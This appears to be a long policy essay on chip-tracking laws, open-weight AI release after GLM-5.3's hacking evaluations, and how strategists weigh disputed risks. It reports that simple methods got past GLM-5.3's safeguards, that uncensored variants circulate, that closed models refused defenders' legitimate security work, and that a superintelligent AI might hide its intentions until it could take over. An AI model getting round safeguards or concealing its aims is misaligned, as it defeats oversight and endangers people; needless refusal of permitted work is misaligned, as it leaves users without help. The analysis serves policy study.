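In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that locating its chips would require entirely new technology, that smugglers could easily fake the results, and that tracking would create security holes, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Semafor's report. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association may not have been independent of Nvidia. One of its former officials told CBS News that Nvidia had come to dominate its lobbying.

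On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, the weaker chip that Washington had just allowed the company to sell in China again. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking features and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence of a back door, and it had a reason to steer Chinese buyers towards domestic chips.

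Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that kill switches and back doors "would be a gift to hackers". The company's slogan became "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Locating a chip is different from turning it off, so Nvidia could consistently have accepted location checks while rejecting kill switches, but at the time it resisted both.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of the bill's requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

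He backs the bill, but one of Nvidia's own products partly supports his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that it could show which country the chips were in. The earlier objections may still have been sincere, because a check that locates a cooperative customer's chips may be much easier to build than one that a smuggler can't fool.

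On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to testify privately in the House, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The company said it aimed to help combat "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software sends read-only data about each server to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it also uses communication delays to assess location.

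Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number smuggled to China in two years, by the estimate Tavenner cites. Nvidia gave no deadline for the new requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, no penalties for customers who ignore it. Server owners install the software themselves. A smuggler who removed the chips would stop running it, so Nvidia would have to notice which chips had stopped reporting and ask why.

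The Megaspeed case shows that a manufacturer can lose track of its chips without such a system. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, worth about $787 million, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Importing chips into Malaysia is not smuggling, but the records show that someone was still supplying a customer Nvidia thought it had cut off.

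### Enforcement, buyers and dependent countries

Tracking would help people who support chip denial on liberty grounds, though probably less than the smuggling figures suggest. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing capacity, preventing all of the smuggling would have left China with two-thirds as much. If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, as estimated earlier, the American lead would have grown by about two months. Preventing half of the smuggling would have added less than one month. The Act would also do little about chips already in China, because it applies to chips as companies export or transfer them.

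Judged by survival, an extra month or two matters only if American developers spend it on safety, which the Act doesn't require. A better reason to support the Act is that an international treaty would need a register of where large groups of chips are, and the March text would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty. Someone who judges by survival could therefore value the optional record more than the tracking itself.

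Buyers' privacy depends heavily on which mechanism Commerce picks. A timed reply shows only that a chip is within some distance of a server, not its street address or what it is computing. An audit lets outsiders into the building. Monitoring software is less intrusive than an audit but more intrusive than a timed reply. It sends a supplier information about its customers' equipment, and cloud providers may not want Nvidia to know that much about their business.

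Monitoring also creates security risks. Lava examined DCGM Exporter, another Nvidia monitoring tool, and found that nearly 300 organisations had left it open to the internet, which let anyone see what chips they had. A flaw that Nvidia has since fixed also let outsiders crash the monitoring. If the law required such software, an attacker could use a similar flaw to make an honest company's chips stop reporting and look smuggled. A well-designed timed reply would expose much less, so these risks bear more on which mechanism to choose than on whether to track chips.

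According to the findings in the bill as its House sponsors introduced it, tracking could allow "larger shipments" to partner countries, as O'Gara and colleagues had also argued. But the parts of the bill that Rehman quotes do not require the government to sell more to a country whose chips pass every check. Commerce's November limits restrict shipments to Southeast Asia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates instead of expanding them.

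If tracking led to more generous sales, that new fact might persuade people who judge the law by fairness to support it. Their other complaint would remain even if the checks worked perfectly and leaked nothing. The Act covers only chips that leave the United States, and the buyers who must submit to it had no vote on it. Someone who judges the law only by whether China gets the chips could accept all of that and still call it good, so this disagreement comes from the standard each side uses.

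Mistrust could undo some of the benefit. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether embedded controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology. China's complaint came before any such controls existed, which suggests that a government inclined to distrust American chips will do so with or without them. Vipra had predicted this kind of suspicion in 2024. Neutral buyers may respond better to evidence, and the software that Fleet Intelligence installs on servers is open-source, so they can at least inspect that part of the system.

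### The steps from tracking to remote control

A tracking system tells officials where a chip is. It becomes remote control when somebody can use the chip's reported location, or its failure to report one, to stop it from working. The steps between tracking and remote control differ in how much control they add and in whether the bill allows them.

| Further step | What it would add | Position under the known texts of the bill |
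|---|---|---|
| A record of every exported chip and its user | Officials know whom to question or pressure | Allowed but optional |
| Suppliers withhold updates, repairs or new orders after failed checks | Pressure on the owner while the chip keeps running | Not ruled out, and Nvidia hasn't announced its penalties |
| Geofencing, in which a chip slows or stops outside an approved area | The chip enforces the export rule itself | Not required, and not clearly banned |
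| Operating licences that expire | The chip stops unless somebody renews its permission | Not required, and Foster plans a separate bill |

The non-profit Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker, providing that nobody may read the Act as "requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This stops Commerce from claiming that Congress ordered it to demand a kill switch. It probably also stops Commerce from demanding one as an "enhanced" mechanism under the Act, though a government lawyer could argue that allowing Commerce to require a kill switch is different from requiring one. The clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. Nor does it clearly limit the department's older, broader export powers, which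 might let it make a shut-off feature a condition of a licence.

A chip that proves its location already has a secret key, a way to answer a server and firmware that the manufacturer can update. A small firmware change could slow the chip whenever it missed a check, much as an expired licence would. Fleet Intelligence can't currently do this because its software only reads data from the servers.

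Foster intends to propose a law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects. That would give officials a power over users that counts as a danger under the liberty criterion, and the tracking law would already have supplied much of the equipment needed. Congress could make such a requirement harder to impose by replacing the clause on what the Act requires with one that forbids the department to require a mechanism that disables a chip under any export law.

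## Open-weight release, 2026

Chip laws can slow the training of new models, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This limit mattered more in 2026, when Chinese developers published models that matched the best American ones of a few months earlier. Much of the debate over open-weight release since then has been about hacking, because testers can measure that risk fairly directly.

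### A gap of months

To measure the gap, testers give an open model and several older closed ones the same tasks. They find the closed model with the closest results and count the months between the two releases. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of this kind for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst without security training to ones suited to someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released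 almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

The network result is the weaker of the two because AISI had few such networks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly stronger than they look. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

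The gap in general ability is similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model comparable to one OpenAI had released six months earlier, with a gap of four months on hacking alone. Epoch AI, whose index combines scores from many tests, had put the general gap at about four months since January.

When closed models are improving quickly, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into a working attack. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

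### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had rewarded during training for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, which Z.ai hadn't intended. If so, a developer can't easily train a model to find flaws for defenders without also making it better at exploiting them.

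Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to assess and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is not an independent observer, since Concordia AI has worked with Z.ai on a risk framework for open models.

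Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. That restriction can work on Z.ai's own servers, but not for anyone who has the weights. Within days of the release, several developers had published altered versions.

### Anthropic's study and the independent checks

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of that could do this.

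Anthropic ran two sets of automated tests in isolated environments. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic also drew 100 tasks at random from its own benchmark, which requires a model to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos on 6%, while Kimi K3 and a recent DeepSeek model succeeded on none.

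These results can't show which of the two is better. If the 410 attempts were independent, the 1.5-point difference between 12.2% and 13.7% would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. Repeated attempts at the same flaw aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

In a third kind of test, researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, a researcher spent less than an hour while the model worked for about a day. The model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The researchers were professionals, so the session doesn't show what a novice could do.

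GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests, but simple methods got past its safeguards in most or all of Anthropic's tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* finds the GLM-5.3 result unsurprising, since altered versions of open models are common. It adds that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, which would put off many amateurs, and that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public.

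The study's main finding matches a government assessment published 12 days earlier. CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 might have been the best model an ordinary criminal could get.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 separately and found it weaker than Anthropic's comparison with Mythos might suggest. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. In a bug-finding test, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's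 *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may therefore have remembered some of the bugs it appeared to discover. None of these tests measured real attacks.

### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Safeguards that reliably stop criminals also stop many defenders. Claude Opus and Fable were among the closed models that blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack, which led its staff to use GLM-5.2 instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that when the non-profit SaferAI tested models on offensive hacking, GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

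Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Closed models are misused too, but CBS News reports that Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

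### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July, press reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In response, Microsoft organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Willison counted 235 signatories by early August. The signers argue that open weights let universities and small firms use advanced AI without paying frontier prices. They expect competition among model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to spread the gains. They also want customers to be able to keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

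The signers concede that nobody can control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Many of the signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, cloud companies rent those chips out, and hundreds of start-ups build products on cheap models. OpenAI, which signed late, has a less obvious interest because it mostly sells access to closed models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in favour of access to more models and had given $26 million to a fund supporting Trump.

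Amodei didn't sign. On 27 July he replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that a ban on American businesses would do nothing about a secret model built for the Chinese army, or about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said it would mainly protect companies like his own from competition.

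He rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wanted the mandatory tests he proposed for all capable models to settle the matter.

A rule that treats open and closed models alike could still work mostly against open ones. Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at hacking. The closed model may pass a test because its developer can filter requests and cut off users. A fair test of the open model would have to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss, so the open model may fail. Mandatory testing would then amount to a ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. Scott Alexander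 noticed this too, and called Anthropic's statement ambiguous because it supports only models without dangerous abilities, while the industry expected open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. Tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that open models reached that level in less than a year.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the political version of this objection, that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open ones to other countries. Anthropic has an interest in restricting open models, because it sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and accuses Chinese companies of copying Claude. Amodei's position would serve that interest, but he opposes the ban that would serve it most directly.

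The argument that open models keep power from concentrating doesn't depend on whether they help attackers or defenders more in hacking. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, led the 2023 paper that warned against publishing the most capable models. She has since said that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Someone can value openness as a check on power and still want the most dangerous models to be released later.

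The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 encourages cross-border open-source communities and calls for safety guidelines for them. China gains influence when foreign developers build on its models, and Z.ai's delay shows that a Chinese company can also see some value in caution.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

In an August essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for a different kind of neutrality from Amodei's. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable in the long run, but he doesn't want people who worry about AI risk to use up their influence trying to ban them.

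He thinks voters and politicians resent even the smallest sacrifice to prepare for a disaster, then overreact as soon as a small one happens. Campaigning in advance therefore makes sense only if acting after the first disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win. He excludes hacking because he expects governments to act once criminals have caused billions of dollars in damage, long before the internet collapses.

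Bioterrorism is harder to fit in. Alexander points out that the median number of deaths in recorded attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an attack that kills two people would be enough to bring a ban.

He names the best objection himself, which is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that no small attack may happen in between. If attempts arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, and the window between mild and extreme help lasts t years, the chance of at least one warning is

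1 − e^(−λt)

If there is one attempt every two years on average and the window lasts six months (invented figures), the chance of at least one attempt during the window is about 22%. With four attempts a year, it is 86%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. His plan is much safer if attacks do become more frequent, but nobody has good data on whether they will.

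His plan also relies on a ban that arrives after the weights have spread, so it could stop the next model but not the one that caused the disaster. The damage would be limited if that model could only double an attacker's chances, but if it could raise them much more, regulation would come too late, just as he fears it would for takeover.

Alexander accepts these risks partly because he shares the other side's aim of keeping users independent of AI companies, and he thinks the ways to do that without open weights are fewer and harder. He is also reassured that closed models stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to prepare for a dangerous open one. AISI puts the lead at four months, which would leave them less time.

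### What a ban could still do

A ban on using Chinese models would deprive law-abiding American companies of a cheap tool without stopping criminals from using it. It would also have prevented Hugging Face's investigators from using GLM-5.2. The best justification for a ban is probably the fear of secret loyalties, since a foreign developer could train a model to misbehave inside a ministry or a power company. A rule against using untested models in critical systems would address that danger without banning Chinese models everywhere.

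A ban on publishing model weights would have to bind developers in both China and the United States. If only American developers complied, the best open models would still be a few months behind the frontier, and they would all be Chinese. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes how the June order against Fable 5 had already given Chinese developers an opening.

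Copies that people already have would survive either ban. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the usual name for models with their refusals removed. But most people have to rent the hardware for the largest models, so governments could require cloud companies to refuse to run the most dangerous ones. This would hinder amateurs much more than states or well-funded gangs. It would also remove some of the independence that makes open weights attractive by the liberty criterion.

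By early December, Congress was not close to restricting open weights. None of the reported terms of the three AI bills in the annual defence package would stop a developer from publishing a model. Foster's planned bill on chip licences could affect open models indirectly, because whoever controls a chip's licence can stop the chip whatever model it is running.

### Tests, delays and filtered data

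Testing before release is the one measure Amodei and some of his opponents could both accept, if only to replace guesses with evidence. Even the letter's signers ask for rigorous evaluation and for protections based on demonstrated harms. Testing works only if developers everywhere take part, but Amodei thinks China might agree to it for biological weapons, since a pandemic would hurt China too.

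Delay helps if defenders use the time. Suppose defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every three months (an invented rate). The longer they have before an equally capable open model appears, the larger the share of flaws they will have fixed.

| Head start for defenders | Share of flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% |
| 4 months | 60% |
| 7 months | 80% |
| 10 months | 90% |

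On these figures, Z.ai's two-week pause achieves little by itself, and the head start of months that closed developers give defenders matters far more. Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, Fasano and colleagues report. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair, so users may gain protection more slowly than flaws are found. The gap that AISI measured is shrinking, which shortens the head start even though nobody decided to shorten it.

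Filtering training data is better suited to limiting biological risks than hacking risks. A developer can leave out texts on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, although OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss made little difference to the model's biology scores. Hacking knowledge is much harder to filter out, because a model that can repair code can usually also find ways to break it.

Researchers are also trying to build models that resist tampering, but a recent preprint mentioned by Newsroom America found no method that withstands every attack. Amodei points to work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which a developer might be able to remove before publishing the model. If that worked reliably, it would settle much of the dispute over biology, and the letter's signers would have no obvious reason to object.

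### Verdicts by criterion

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the tasks that could also help someone make a weapon. More than a year earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had been unable to rule out that a closed model could seriously help amateurs make such weapons. Open models have therefore probably reached the first level in Greenblatt's table, though written tests alone can't confirm this. He thought that publishing a model's weights at that level would cause many deaths but might still be good overall.

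The table applies each criterion to a model like GLM-5.3. The verdicts are rough, because nobody has measured either the attacks such a model causes or the ones it prevents.

| Criterion | Verdict on publishing it | Level at which the verdict would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term harm | Probably harmful | Good for weaker models that add little to what attackers already have |
| Survival | Slightly good, if outside safety research benefits | Harmful once a model greatly speeds up AI research or can keep itself running without people |
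| Liberty | Good | Harmful once a small group could use it to overpower a state, or once an attack brings lasting emergency controls |
| Fairness | Good for access, doubtful for security | Harmful once it finds flaws faster than poorer countries can repair their systems |
| Flourishing | Probably good, if dispersed power leads to better futures | Harmful at about the same level as for survival |
| Suffering | Unclear | Harmful once anyone could use it to create large numbers of suffering minds |

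The near-term harm and liberty rows contain a criterion reversal, since they could still differ even if everyone agreed on the effects of GLM-5.3. By contrast, Amodei and the letter's signers disagree about a factual question, whether attackers or defenders gain more. Records of real attacks could eventually settle that question for hacking, but for biology such evidence might come only from an attack that killed people.

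## How strategists reason when the sign is disputed

Long before the dispute over GLM-5.3, Bostrom (2014) called arguments that reverse a verdict "crucial considerations". In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave in Oxford, he compared encountering one to being a hiker who is working out how much water to carry and which exact bearing to follow, and then notices that the compass needle has come loose. These fine adjustments stop mattering because the hiker may be walking in the wrong direction.

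### Ladders and frames

Under Bostrom's strict definition, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of some broad goal, such as getting a technology sooner, while the standard of evaluation stays fixed, so the reversal is factual. He also allowed for a looser version in which people come to doubt the standard itself, but spent most of the talk on the strict one.

A series of crucial considerations can point in alternating directions, which Bostrom called a deliberation ladder. His technology example was whether to put more money into nanotechnology. Parts of the argument in that example come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

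| Consideration | Verdict on extra funding |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy | For |
| It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction | Against |
| Somebody will develop it anyway, so responsible people should get there first | For |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so money only shortens the time to prepare | Against |
| Nobody prepares seriously until a big project starts, and a project that starts early takes longer | For |
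| Superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the other way round, so it should come first | Against |
| Open opposition would alienate the scientists whom safety advocates hope to influence | Don't oppose it, and work with them |

If AI is substituted for nanotechnology, the middle rows describe much of the debate about speeding up allied laboratories. Someone could accept each row in turn without changing their values. Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder ended at the last row.

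He suggested that such ladders are rarer in private life because billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career and have learned from the results, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on steering a civilisation over millions of years. If he is right, verdicts under the near-term harm criterion should be steadier than those under the survival or flourishing criteria, because people can count deaths in the next few years.

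Bostrom proposed deciding whether a few broad quantities are good or bad before judging particular plans. A useful quantity has to be easy to recognise and clearly good or bad. "Expected value" fails the first test because nobody can tell whether a given act increases it, and the number of people in a room fails the second because nobody knows whether more is better. He tentatively favoured slower progress in computer hardware, faster progress in controlling AI and more international cooperation, but he couldn't tell whether economic growth was good or bad.

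He also wanted the first team to build powerful AI to have a lead of many years, so that it could slow down for safety. This guess makes sense by the survival criterion. But in Davidson and colleagues' account, the path to an AI-enabled coup also begins with one project having a long lead, so whether even a broad quantity like lead time helps or harms can depend on the criterion.

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described two opposing frames in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on the blog Cold Takes. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing AI too fast, so the priorities are coordination and trust between powers. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is which governments and companies develop advanced AI first. Investing in a favoured laboratory or taking a hard line with a rival country looks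 important in the competition frame and harmful in the caution frame.

Karnofsky thought much of the dispute between the frames came from a factual question, how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, rather than from rival values. People who expect it to be very hard tend to favour caution, because rushing raises the chance of the worst outcome. People who expect it to be easy assume that whoever builds advanced AI will be able to use it, so they care about who builds it. He cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the chance that AI not doing what people intend would drastically damage the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

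Values still affect these judgments. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as worse than a hostile scramble between powers that already have advanced technology, but he allowed in a footnote that some scrambles could be worse, for instance if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. The frames also don't determine what a person should do. Someone in the caution frame might want to move fast now, to give one country a lead that it can use for safety.

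Karnofsky also listed actions he thought good in either frame, including technical alignment research. Whether that research belongs on the list has since become less certain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment techniques can raise the risk of misuse, and Tomasik's near misses are a reason to doubt that the research is good when success is judged by how much suffering results.

### What practitioners say when asked

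Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked specialists how they would feel about money going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing existential risk but broader than a single project. The answers could show which goals some specialists want to fund and others want to stop. The survey also asked for each person's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage advanced AI and get lasting good outcomes. The think tank wrote to 229 people it considered knowledgeable in October and November 2022, and 107 replied.

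The respondents' answers are hard to use in public argument. Rethink Priorities first shared a summary on request and later opened the folder to anyone with the link, but it still expects readers to follow its information-sharing policy. The respondents also replied before the debate over open weights took its present form.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a survey that asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading companies should do. On average, 85.2% of the 51 who replied agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Of those who replied, 98% wanted companies to assess risks before deployment, test models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit them.

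This consensus settles little about strategy, because the survey was based on the premise that the companies exist and are building powerful AI. People who want the United States to outpace China on AI and people who want a worldwide halt can both support audits in the meantime. Most of the practices also have little downside by any standard of success, and such measures rarely help by one standard and harm by another.

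Disagreement was highest on practices that affect AI races and openness. Of those who rated each practice, 16.2% opposed avoiding sudden jumps in capability, 15.4% opposed having laboratories scrutinise each other, and 13.7% opposed a rule against unsafe open-sourcing. Each percentage represents only a few people (13.7% of 51 is seven). People who disagree about which models are dangerous can also agree to a rule against "unsafe" open-sourcing.

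*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 specialists conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and then asked, "Could this backfire in some way?"

Several interviewees could see how a strategy meant to help might do harm. Ben Cottier, who favoured work on governing compute, conceded that regulation might slow careful countries and let a reckless one build powerful AI first. Five interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all founded partly out of concern for safety, was probably bad. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT made governments pay attention to AI.

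Nora Belrose disagreed with most of the others about both the facts and how to weigh the outcomes. She put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality, which she called potentially a "fate worse than death", at about 5%. She therefore favoured open models. She also argued that they might slow frontier AI development, since a company such as Mistral takes revenue that OpenAI would have spent on new capabilities.

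The interviews show the range of opinion, not how common each opinion is. The interviewer didn't put every point to everyone, so a count of five means only that five people raised a point. All 17 interviewees already took existential risk from AI seriously. Several of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to interview.

### Six moves

Strategists who can't agree on a sign still have to do something, and they tend to make one of six moves.

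The oldest approach is to judge a strategy by its effect on the largest risk. Bostrom's version is a rule of thumb called Maxipok, "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". Greenblatt's estimate for open weights is similar, because in it a tiny fall in takeover risk outweighs 100,000 expected deaths a year.

Judging a strategy by its effect on the largest risk can go wrong even when everyone agrees which risk that is, because the strategy may barely affect it. Suppose a takeover would be 100 times as bad as a pandemic, and a strategy cuts the chance of takeover by 0.01 percentage points but raises the chance of a pandemic by 2 points. The benefit is 100 × 0.01 = 1 and the harm is 2, so the strategy does more harm than good. The rule also can't resolve a criterion reversal, where a strategy helps by one standard and harms by another, because people need a standard to say which risk is largest.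 Bostrom noted that anyone who feared a "hell scenario" might accept slightly more existential risk to avoid it, which is how someone using the suffering criterion would reason.

Strategists can tie their verdict on publishing model weights to a capability level, so the question becomes how long developers should keep publishing. Sutskever did this in 2016, and Greenblatt did it in more detail. This works well when the dispute is about facts, because people who share a criterion can agree in advance on which test result would change their minds. When people use different criteria, it only narrows the dispute, because those who prioritize preventing near-term harm and those who prioritize survival still disagree about models between Greenblatt's first level and his higher ones.

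Many strategies are bundles, and splitting them can show that some parts help while others harm. In the FAR AI interviews, Ajeya Cotra said that work is harmful if it adds raw power without improving understanding or control, but she favoured work that hugely improves understanding even if it also speeds up AI. Richard Ngo drew a similar line between "engineering", which makes systems as powerful as possible as fast as possible, and "science", which makes their behaviour predictable. Splitting can resolve a criterion reversal if one part is good by every criterion in dispute. For openness, that part may be publishing safety methods without publishing code. But the parts may be inseparable, as Z.ai found when training a model to find security flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

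A person can also judge an act differently from a campaign for or against it. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, Alex Turner would prefer AI to progress more slowly but opposes the proposals for a pause, which he considers a panicked response to baseless fears. Greenblatt thinks publishing some dangerous weights would probably do good but won't campaign for it, and Alexander doesn't want people worried about takeover to spend their influence on a ban.

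Cold Takes explains how a campaign can backfire even when its message is true. In its example, someone tries to convince a friend that AI will be very powerful and very dangerous. The power is easier to understand than the danger, so the friend rushes to make sure that the right country builds it first. Campaigning for a policy is therefore a separate strategy from the policy itself, and may have a different sign. Separating them doesn't resolve either kind of reversal, but it can stop people with opposite verdicts from fighting over it. It doesn't help legislators who have to vote on a ban.

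Building safeguards into a strategy changes what it does, for example by requiring several states to approve changes to the rules on AI chips. A safeguard resolves a criterion reversal if it removes nearly all the harm under one criterion while keeping the benefit under the other. But supporters may get the strategy adopted without the safeguard.

Take the invented strategy that cuts takeover risk by 2 points and adds 1 point of authoritarian risk, and suppose safeguards change these figures to 1.5 and 0.1. For someone who thinks authoritarian rule five times as bad as takeover, the strategy is worth 2 − 5 = −3 without the safeguards and 1.5 − 0.5 = +1 with them. If q is the chance that the safeguards last, that person should support the package only when

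q × 1 − (1 − q) × 3 > 0

or when q is above 75%. The fate of the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates suggests that this is a demanding figure.

The remaining option is to wait. In *Call to vigilance*, Karnofsky (2021) advised readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. Bostrom likewise warned against hasty, irreversible steps. Suppose a strategy has a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. Acting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If a year of research would reveal which case is true, waiting is worth 0.6, less any benefit lost to the delay, so waiting is better unless the delay destroys at least two-thirds of the benefit.

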